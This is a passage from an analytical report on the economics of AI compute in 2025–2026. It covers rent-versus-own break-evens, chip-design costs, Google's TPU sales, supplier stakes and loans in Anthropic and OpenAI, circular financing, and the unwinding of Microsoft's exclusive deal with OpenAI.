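Prices from recent deals allow a rough estimate of the break-even. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) puts the rent for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million a year per megawatt, compared with $2 million for a powered shell without chips. According to Hutcheson, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for just over a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, or roughly $34 million per megawatt. If those chips last five years, they cost about $7 million a year. Adding the shell, and perhaps $2 million for interest and electricity, brings the total to $11 million, so the break-even is about 70%. This is only a guide, because a megawatt of TPUs doesn't do the same work as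 a megawatt of Vera Rubin chips.

Rents also vary. Forkast reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity in Norway. That is about $12.5 million per megawatt per year, a rent that would raise the break-even to almost 90%.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab pays for idle machines whether it rents or owns, so the break-even rule no longer applies. Owning would cost $11 million and renting $16 million. But the $5 million difference also pays the landlord for taking the risk that the chips will age quickly. If they lasted only three years, owning would cost between $15 million and $16 million, almost as much as renting.

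The year of purchase also affects an owner's costs. Matsuoka compares the cost of moving data out of a chip's memory, a step that limits how fast a model can produce text. Moving a petabyte costs about $0.174 on chips bought at 2026's high memory prices, but only $0.054 on older H100s whose owners have already paid for them. The gap narrows from 3.2 times to about 1.9 times for chips bought in 2027. During a shortage, the owners of old chips can charge far more than their costs, so a buyer of new chips may not notice this disadvantage. In a glut, the owners of old chips could undercut that buyer for years.

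### Paying for an alternative

A lab may also want a second source of compute to get better terms from the first. In the earlier contract example, the lab's outside option was worth 20, and splitting the gain equally gave a price of 55. The price falls by half of any increase in the outside option, so raising that option to 30 would lower the price to 50.

If keeping the second source ready costs 4 a year, the lab gains 1 a year even if it never uses it. If it costs 6, the lab loses money unless it also uses the second source. The two companies together are worse off by whatever the lab spends, because the lower price only moves money from the other company to the lab.

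The threat also has to be believable. Software that runs on TPUs doesn't help a lab bargain with Nvidia if Google has no TPUs to spare, and Google says capacity for 2027 is very hard to get. A lab may have to reserve and keep using some capacity on the second chip before the first supplier takes the threat seriously.

Supporting several types of chip is expensive because engineers have to adapt the software to each one and test it. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its software for dividing work among them took "years of significant investment" to build, according to the prospectus quoted by Forlini.

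Switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs is getting easier, though. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework created at Meta, whereas two widely used programs for running models on TPUs relied on Google's own framework, JAX. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that new versions of both programs work directly with PyTorch, mostly without developers having to rewrite their models. Meta was already using one of the programs in October 2026 to serve its AI products. Easier switching gives Nvidia's customers a better alternative to bargain with, even if they never buy a TPU.

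### Designing a chip

A company that buys enough accelerators can save money by designing its own. Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $30,000, and a company can spend $2 billion designing its own chip and then have each one made for $20,000. If the two chips are equally good, the design pays for itself after 200,000 chips. If the company's chip does only 80% as much work, the company needs $25,000 worth of its own chips to replace each Nvidia chip, and it must replace 400,000 Nvidia chips to break even. Few companies other than very large buyers can reach such numbers.

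A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, but it still has to buy expensive memory from the same three makers as everyone else. Partly for this reason, Matsuoka gives a newcomer that puts its own chip in a new data centre only a 25% chance of success, with a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss. Stopping to reconsider at planned stages could cut the chance of losing the money invested to about 24%. These odds depend on many assumptions about prices and demand.

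Amazon is already established and has a very large customer for its chips. Anthropic's agreement of April 2026 covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to InterCapital. This commitment reduces the risk that Amazon will design a chip and then fail to fill its data centres with it. クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) describes how Amazon has since been making Trainium more widely available.

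OpenAI is closer to the newcomer in Matsuoka's estimate. In October 2025 it announced that it would design accelerators with Broadcom and deploy 10 gigawatts of them between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. This would make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia and more dependent on Broadcom, which also helps Google make TPUs.

### Google sells chips to its rivals

Google used to offer TPUs mainly through its own cloud. In July 2026 its executives described an early-stage business selling them as hardware, although Google still keeps most of them for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By September, the head of Google Cloud was saying that its TPU business was twice as large as the nearest hyperscaler's (ServerNews, 2026, *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*).

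Google's customers now include several direct competitors. InterCapital describes the Anthropic deal listed in the table below. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reports OpenAI's plan, citing one person familiar with it. Parekh covers Oracle, and the Meta figures come from Faisal (2026), *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*.

| Customer | Date of news | What it is getting |
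|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 to 2031, supplied by Broadcom |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Plans to buy TPUs; volume and price unknown |
| Oracle | October 2026 | Will rent TPUs to its own cloud customers |
| Meta | December 2026 | Close to renting about 375 megawatts for five years from Crux AI, a venture backed by Google's parent company and the investment firm Blackstone; also close to a separate deal with Google Cloud |

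Selling TPUs brings Google revenue and lets it spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips. Google will guarantee other companies' rent to win business. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, describes these guarantees as the way Google sells TPUs, and puts the maximum it could owe at almost seven times the previous September's figure.

Companies that buy or rent Google's TPUs become less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Google, which owns the rival Gemini models. Buying the chips protects them better than renting, because Google can't take back a TPU it has sold. But Google would still decide when OpenAI gets the next generation of TPUs.

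### Anthropic's chips and data centres

Anthropic says that using several types of chip lets it match each task to the best-suited chip. Using several types also gives each supplier a reason to worry about losing business to the others. PitchBook, a company that provides data to investors, estimated in mid-2026 that an emergency move away from SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity, software changes and slower service (PitchBook, 2026). PitchBook made this estimate before the larger SpaceX deal, and seems to have assumed that Anthropic could find somewhere to move to. If it couldn't, the lost sales would cost far more.

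The variety of Anthropic's chips may not last. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share of them to peak in 2027, and custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of the total by the end of the decade. If Anthropic then had to replace Broadcom's chips, its other suppliers would need to provide more than three times as much capacity as before. Anthropic could come to depend on Broadcom and Google much as other labs once depended on Nvidia.

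Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for its own data centres, could reduce the company's costs by removing the cloud provider's margin. Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute spending and to bring "long-term economic advantages". It had already promised in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

The plan makes Anthropic more like an owner, although its partners will run the sites. Anthropic has agreed to five-year leases, so it will bear more of the cost if it doesn't need the capacity. It also has to wait for construction. Microsoft has to wait more than a year for its first new building at Abilene to get power, even though the site is next to an existing campus. A lab that decides to leave its landlord today therefore still needs to rent somewhere for a year or more.

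### Microsoft's own models

The same bargaining logic applies to models. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, and it has now developed large models of its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that a revised agreement leaves Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly.

Microsoft's models can be useful even if they are worse than OpenAI's. If they raise Microsoft's outside option by 10, an equal split moves 5 from OpenAI to Microsoft. Because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, it loses roughly 1.4 of that through its stake and keeps about 3.6. Microsoft could justify spending up to that amount on the models as a hedge, and more if they also served customers.

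But to train its own models, Microsoft needs GPUs that it could otherwise use for Copilot or rent out through Azure. OpenAI now has another reason to get its compute from companies that aren't building rival models. Google is an odd choice in that respect, because it has one of the strongest competing models.

### Meta buys capacity and plans to sell it

On 1 July 2026, less than two weeks after news of Meta's large deal with Crusoe, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell excess capacity. According to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta could sell access to AI models that run on its machines or rent out the computing power itself. Meta and Anthropic were discussing a $10 billion lease that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026), though Forkast calls the talks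 preliminary.

Being able to rent out idle machines makes owning more attractive. In the first example, suppose the lab could earn 30 a year from a unit that was always idle, and proportionately less from one that was idle part of the time. The break-even level of use would fall from 60% to about 43%. At that level, owning would cost 43 (60 minus the 17 earned from others), the same as renting. Meta can therefore afford to build more than it is sure to need. But it is most likely to have spare machines in a slump, when other companies have them too and rents are low.

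Matsuoka takes Meta's plan as a sign that it has lowered its forecast of its own needs. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has denied that Meta has a surplus and said that demand was so strong that renting capacity out was more profitable, according to 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026). Meta's two TPU deals, each worth tens of billions of dollars, fit his account better, because a company with too much compute would be unlikely to rent more. Both accounts could still be partly right, since Meta might be short of machines in 2027 and expect a surplus later, or have spare chips that don't suit the work it wants to do. Faisal adds that construction delays make renting faster than building.

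### Where the conflict goes

A company that owns its chips, data centres and models does not have to bargain over them with outside suppliers. Its divisions still compete for the chips, as DeepMind and Google Cloud do, but the chief executive can decide how to divide them without a division threatening to leave.

A cloud company that designs its own chips still has to buy from others further up the supply chain. Google, Amazon and Nvidia all need TSMC's factories and the same kinds of memory, so one that stops buying Nvidia's chips starts competing with Nvidia for wafers. In a shortage, its own design may save it money without increasing the total number of accelerators.

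A company that rents computing power and also sells its surplus competes with its own suppliers. Meta is an important customer of two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. Their shares fell 10.8% and 12.4% on the day Bloomberg reported Meta's cloud plan, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Investors feared that Meta would buy less from them and compete for their other customers. A neocloud facing that risk has reason to find other large customers before Meta's contracts end, and to be careful about what it tells Meta until then.

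### How Nvidia has responded

Nvidia has tried to keep selling to customers that design their own chips. In May 2025 it introduced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies build Nvidia's high-speed connections into their processors. In December 2025 Amazon said its future Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion. Nvidia loses the sale of the accelerators in such a system but can still sell the technology that connects them.

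Nvidia has also argued that its chips are better. After reports in November 2025 that Meta might use Google's TPUs, Nvidia said it was "delighted by Google's success" but that its own products were "a generation ahead of the industry". It stressed that its products could run every AI model, which matters to a cloud company that doesn't know what its next customer will need.

Nvidia has supported neoclouds, but Google is now trying to persuade the same companies to adopt its TPUs (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*). Nvidia has also backed OpenAI financially, but the lab still plans to buy Google's chips.

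Nvidia has probably lost little so far from customers switching to TPUs, because during a shortage another customer will usually take the GPUs. It would lose more in a glut, when it would need those customers back but they would already have software that runs on other chips.

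## Using shares, loans and guarantees to align supplier and customer

A supplier can give itself a financial stake in a customer's success by buying its shares, lending it money or guaranteeing its rent. Google and Amazon, for example, compete with Anthropic and rent compute to it, but they also own a large part of it, so they lose money if it does badly.

### How a stake changes the decision to refuse

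Without a stake, refusing a rival pays if d × M > m, meaning that the profit on the sales the supplier wins back is more than the rental margin it gives up. A supplier that owns part of the rival also loses its share of what the rival would have earned. Refusing then pays only if

d × M > m + s × π

where s is the supplier's share of the rival and π is the rival's profit on each unit of capacity after paying rent.

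In the earlier example, the supplier gained 5 by refusing to rent to its rival and gave up 4 in rent, so it refused. Suppose the rival would earn 8 from the capacity and the supplier owns 14% of the rival. Refusing now also costs the supplier its 1.12 share of those earnings, or 5.12 in total, so it rents. With a stake below 12.5%, it would still refuse.

A stake of this size can change the supplier's decision only if the decision was already close. If the supplier gained 8 by refusing to rent, it would have to own half the rival for renting to be equally profitable.

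Actual shareholdings may have a stronger effect than one year's profit suggests, because a share price also reflects the profits that investors expect later. Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic after its stock-market listing, a stake worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. A 10% fall from that price would reduce the value of their stake by more than $30 billion.

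But the manager who allocates chips may not care about the value of the stake, especially if the company judges that manager by how well its own AI model does. The supplier can also sell its shares. If Google sold its stake in Anthropic, it would still control its TPUs but would have less reason to rent them to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the non-voting shares that its partners hold generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

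### Google's and Amazon's terms

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Both also promised more money under conditions that Zinner describes.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Further money | Up to $20 billion, available until December 2030 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion |
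| What releases it | Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and conditions in certain compute contracts with other companies | Compute-capacity milestones in the contracts between Amazon and Anthropic |
| Ownership cap | 14.99% | 12% |
| If shares would exceed the cap | Interest-free notes | Interest-free notes |

Accounts of Google's promise differ. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, both put the conditional part at $30 billion. Zinner adds that the $20 billion falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

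Google's revenue condition protects it from putting more money into a business that has stopped growing. Anthropic says it has beaten the targets so far, but if it missed one, Google could defer the money just when Anthropic needed it. Amazon's condition ties the money to capacity. This helps Anthropic pay for more compute as it arrives, but a late data centre could leave Anthropic short of both compute and cash. The sizes of the milestones are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet.

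Each investor can waive its own ownership cap, so the caps don't firmly protect Anthropic against a larger stake. Lichtenberg's 28% is slightly more than the two caps combined, so either one company has waived its cap or the contracts count shares differently.

Amazon has already reached its 12% cap once. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that did not convert into shares because the conversion would have taken it above the cap.

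A loan gives a supplier a reason to keep its customer solvent, but not to help it grow beyond that. Suppose a supplier has lent 100 and would recover nothing in a default. If refusing the customer capacity would raise the chance of default from 5% to 7%, refusing adds 2 to the supplier's expected loss. Amazon's loans to Anthropic carry less risk because Amazon also owes Anthropic money under their commercial agreements, and can choose to recover the loans at maturity by withholding some of those payments.

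### Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. This could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity, according to the Reuters story *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL.

Anthropic never receives this money as cash. When the quarterly rent is due, it can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. Rent of $1 billion would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. For notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, the rate is 13%, and the same rent would become a debt of about $1.90 billion. The notes can also convert into shares, in which case Broadcom would be paid for the use of its chips with a stake in Anthropic.

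Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% while it holds more than $100 billion in cash. The loan is more useful as insurance against a bad year, but Anthropic may be unable to use it if its finances get much worse. KSL reports that some defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

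Anthropic's prospectus warns that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest". For example, Broadcom could hold back chips to get better terms on the loan.

### AMD pays its customer in shares

In October 2025 AMD granted its customer OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights, called warrants, in steps as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, starting with the first gigawatt, planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels, up to $600 for the last step.

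If OpenAI earned all the shares and they were worth $600 each, it would have $96 billion of stock, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene implies that a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, including the building, so the warrants would cover more than 40% of the cost. AMD would pay in shares rather than cash, so its other shareholders would own a smaller part of a company that had become much more valuable.

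The warrants give OpenAI a reason to buy more of AMD's chips and to make them work well, since its success with the chips would encourage other customers to leave Nvidia. That reason weakens once OpenAI has earned the shares, because it can then sell them.

### Nvidia's investments and guarantees

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. By early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Under the original plan, OpenAI would have had to keep installing Nvidia's chips to get the next payment. Once Nvidia has paid for a stake, it has less influence over which chips OpenAI buys next.

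Nvidia has promised OpenAI much more than it has invested in the company. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's backstop for OpenAI fell from $250 billion to under $120 billion. A backstop is a promise to step in if someone else doesn't pay, so it may never cost Nvidia anything. Even the smaller figure could be nearly four times Nvidia's $30 billion stake.

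Nvidia has also guaranteed demand for CoreWeave's computing power. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers through April 2032. This makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow, because lenders know that Nvidia will pay for some of the unused capacity. CoreWeave has less need to find customers itself, but Nvidia has a reason to help find them. Google's guarantees of other companies' rent have much the same effect for data centres that use TPUs.

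### Companies that exist to buy chips

Broadcom wants to be paid when it delivers its chips, but Anthropic would rather pay over several years. In June 2026 Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone solved this with a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own particular assets. The vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Quartz (2026) gives the terms of the debt.

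| Notes | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom guarantee them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips, and Broadcom must then cover whatever the vehicle still owes the A noteholders. Suppose the vehicle sold the chips for $15 billion before repaying any of its debt. If all of that money went to the A noteholders, Broadcom would owe them another $15 billion and the B noteholders would get nothing.

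The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 notes. Investors probably demand most of this extra interest because they are relying on Anthropic and its used chips instead of on Broadcom. At the B notes' rate, the $24 billion of A2 notes would pay $660 million more a year.

In October a second vehicle raised $63 billion for chips that Broadcom expects to deliver from 2027. Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the senior debt, the part that lenders can recover first, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, another Reuters story, puts that amount at about $43.5 billion and Broadcom's backstop in the June deal at up to $29 billion. The two guarantees total up to $72.5 billion, but Broadcom would lose that much only if the chips proved worthless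 before the vehicles had repaid any senior debt.

Campbell and Pau of The Information call the June deal a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals were for Nvidia, because Broadcom has less money to fall back on. According to KSL, the credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warns that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk.

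Many more such deals may follow. Apollo (2026) announced that the June platform should make more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity possible. If Broadcom guaranteed all of it on the June terms, it would back more than $500 billion of debt. Broadcom forecasts $230 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2028 financial year, so it will probably have to guarantee a smaller share of later deals or find other guarantors.

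### When the supplier's money comes back

Circular financing means a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker with a 70% gross margin invests 10 in a lab, which spends the 10 on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker has its money back and owns shares priced at 10, in exchange for chips that cost it 3 to make. If the shares turn out to be worth only 5, it's still ahead by 2.

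This can be a sensible discount if the lab couldn't otherwise afford the chips. The chip maker could charge 3 for them instead, but it would make no profit if the lab succeeded, and its other customers would ask for the same price.

In a shortage, the chip maker gives up much more than 3. If another customer would have paid 10 in cash for the same chips, the shares must be worth at least 10 for the deal to pay off. The deal is then an ordinary investment and creates no extra demand.

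In both cases, the chip maker reports sales of 10 and a gross profit of 7. If investors expect that profit every year and value it at 20 times its annual amount, they add 140 to the company's market value. But the deal brought in no cash, and the profit will recur only if the lab finds other money to buy more chips.

Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026). The investments may have added less than that to Nvidia's sales, because some of these companies would have bought its chips anyway, and they also have to pay for staff and buildings.

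### Why the losses come together

Osmonbekov cites an analyst who calls Nvidia "double exposed" if the boom slows, because it could lose sales and the value of its investments at the same time. A guarantee creates the same problem.

Suppose a chip maker normally sells 100 worth of chips a year, earning a gross profit of 70, and has guaranteed 50 of its customers' debt. In a slump its sales fall to 40, so its gross profit falls to 28. Its customers also stop paying their debts. Their used chips sell for only 20 because everybody is selling, and the chip maker has to pay the other 30. This uses up its entire gross profit before it has paid for any research or staff.

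A supermarket chain that had guaranteed the same debt would also lose 30, but its sales would hardly have fallen. Lenders who rely on Broadcom's guarantee therefore need to know how strong its finances would be in a year when Anthropic couldn't pay, because they might be much weaker than they are today.

### Inflated demand or ordinary vendor finance

The sociologist Lee argues against these deals in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (2026). Much of Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI was reportedly credits for its own cloud. OpenAI used the credits, Microsoft recorded the use as revenue, and the growth supported the share price that justified more investment. Lee argues that governments and investors are planning data centres on the basis of demand that is partly "manufactured", and that the companies now depend on one another so much that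 the failure of one could bring down others.

Defenders of these deals point out that suppliers of expensive equipment have long lent money to their customers, as aircraft makers do to airlines. This works as long as the customers eventually earn enough from others to repay the loans. The telecoms equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to young phone companies in the late 1990s and suffered large losses when many of them failed.

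Anthropic's figures mostly support the defence. The share purchases, conditional funding and loans that Zinner and KSL describe total about $98 billion, or 11% of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Its third-quarter 2026 revenue was also well above its compute bill. Some of that revenue comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which buy its models, but Anthropic has thousands of other large customers.

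OpenAI's position in 2025 was weaker. Cape Fear Advisors, citing press reports of its accounts, put its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft. Only about 9% of the revenue came from its investors Microsoft and SoftBank, so most of its sales were to outsiders. But those sales covered less than 40% of its costs, and it needed investors' money for much of the rest.

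Lee doesn't estimate how much of the demand is artificial. During a shortage, the amount has little effect on how many chips suppliers can sell, because other customers are waiting. It matters more to companies planning data centres for 2028, when the investors may have stopped paying.

Lee proposes requiring cloud companies to publish the share of their revenue that comes from companies they have invested in. This is currently hard to work out. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Broadcom called Anthropic only "a customer" in its filing on the June deal, although it had named Anthropic in its press release.

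The value of the investments is also uncertain. Amazon and Anthropic reported values for the same notes that were $15.7 billion apart. Such estimates can greatly affect profits. Nolan reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as its cloud business's operating income in the third quarter. A lender checking whether Amazon can pay its bills should exclude those gains because they aren't cash.

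### What the lenders depend on

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies have to finance the chips and buildings, and they can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. If lenders came to doubt that promise, construction could slow before Anthropic missed a payment.

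The original lenders don't necessarily keep the risk. Other investors took about half of the debt in the June deal, according to Quartz. This spreads any loss more widely but also makes it harder for a regulator to find out who would bear it.

Oracle stands between OpenAI and many of the lenders. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle has to build or lease the data centres and buy the chips before OpenAI pays most of that money. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and it planned to raise about half of the money it sought in 2026 from shares and similar securities.

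Developers have also borrowed against Oracle's promise to rent their buildings. Their lenders get paid as long as Oracle pays its rent, even if OpenAI doesn't pay Oracle. Oracle therefore protects them much as Broadcom protects the holders of the A notes, and it too would have to pay just as it lost its largest customer's business.

Revenue figures from late 2026 are better for Anthropic's lenders than for OpenAI's. Anthropic took in slightly more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, but still made an operating loss. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI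 says it is growing rapidly.

If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, it would not cover the Oracle contract, which would cost an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI would have to grow, raise more money or renegotiate. Investors seem to have noticed how closely the companies depend on one another. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that news about the two companies' earnings pushed down technology shares more widely on 4 December.

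## Judging whether an exclusive deal shuts out rivals

A supplier that invests billions of dollars in a lab may ask for exclusive rights as well as shares. It may want to be the lab's only source of compute, which takes a large customer away from rival cloud companies. It may also want to be the only cloud company that sells the lab's models, which leaves rivals without a product their customers want. Microsoft obtained both rights from OpenAI and gave them up in stages between January 2025 and April 2026.

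### What exclusivity buys and what it costs

An exclusive deal makes a supplier more willing to build, because the customer can't switch to a rival once the data centre is finished. In return, the customer may get a lower price or priority over other customers. But it can't buy from anyone else if the supplier runs short.

Suppose a lab is equally likely to need 100 or 160 units of capacity. Its exclusive supplier has 120 and gives it a discount of 1 on each unit. The lab buys 110 units on average, so the discount is worth 110. If it needs 160, it is 40 units short and can't rent them elsewhere. Each missing unit would have earned it 5 after rent, so it loses 200, or 100 on average across the two cases. The deal is barely worth signing. If the chance of high demand rises to 60%, the discount is worth 112 but the expected loss is 120, so the lab should refuse.

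A right of first refusal restricts the customer less than an exclusive deal does. The lab can look for other offers, but has to let its first supplier match them. This can still keep rivals away, because preparing an offer costs money and the first supplier will match the most attractive ones. Suppose a rival has to spend 2 to prepare an offer that would earn it 6 before that cost. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the first supplier will match, it expects to earn only 1.2, so it makes no offer. If the first supplier is short of capacity and can match only half the time, the rival expects to earn 3 and makes the offer.

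### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The table shows how Microsoft's two exclusive rights changed. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

| | Where OpenAI could get compute | Which clouds could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Microsoft, unless it agreed to an exception | Microsoft |
| January 2025 | Anywhere, but Microsoft could match offers for new capacity | Microsoft |
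| October 2025 | Anywhere | Microsoft for API products, any cloud for others |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Microsoft's |

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had little revenue and needed an enormous computer, which few companies could pay for and build, so its alternatives to a deal with Microsoft were poor. By 2020 Microsoft had built one of the world's five largest publicly known supercomputers for OpenAI's sole use. OpenAI had to move its software to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months after the deal, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Leaving Microsoft would have meant redoing much of that work.

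The success of ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, gave OpenAI better alternatives to Microsoft because other investors and cloud companies wanted to work with it. Microsoft was well protected too, since it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". But OpenAI soon wanted more compute than Microsoft was supplying, and in June 2024 Microsoft agreed to let it use Oracle's data centres as well.

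In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The same day, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity and took a right of first refusal instead. OpenAI now had other companies willing to build and pay for its data centres. Microsoft had plenty of other customers for its GPUs, so it had less reason to finance everything OpenAI wanted. Microsoft was also too short of capacity to match many offers, and OpenAI went on to sign deals with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle.

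By October 2025 OpenAI had more places to buy compute, but it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a for-profit company. It had no good alternative to getting that consent, because some of its investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring. Microsoft received its 27% stake and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and in exchange gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now buy compute from anyone, but it had committed a very large part of its future spending to Microsoft.

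Some of Microsoft's rights still depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. OpenAI's board had been able to limit Microsoft's access to later technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The October agreement required an independent panel to confirm any such declaration, which made a sudden one less likely but left a lot of money depending on a vague term. Suppose Microsoft expects 10 a year from OpenAI for five years, and there is a one-in-four chance that a panel ends the payments after two. Its expected payments fall from 50 to 42.5. Each company therefore has a reason to argue for the definition of AGI that suits it.

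In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI's October agreement reserved API products for Azure and let other products run anywhere. Companies use Frontier to build software on OpenAI's models, so whether it counted as an API product could be disputed.

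Amazon had given OpenAI a better alternative, and Microsoft had good reasons not to sue. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. A lawsuit could have scared off OpenAI's investors and made it harder for OpenAI to pay for those orders. Microsoft had also improved its alternatives to OpenAI by selling Anthropic's models and developing its own.

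The two companies ended the exclusivity on 27 April. Under the new terms, according to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but other companies can have one too. OpenAI will launch products first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. It will also keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The total is now capped, but a declaration of AGI would no longer stop the payments.

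Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as what OpenAI gave up to end exclusivity. The trade could be good for Microsoft. Suppose it earns 30 from reselling the models, after running costs, and pays OpenAI 20 of that, leaving 10. If it stops paying the 20 but loses 40% of its sales to other clouds, it keeps 18.

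### Defining the market

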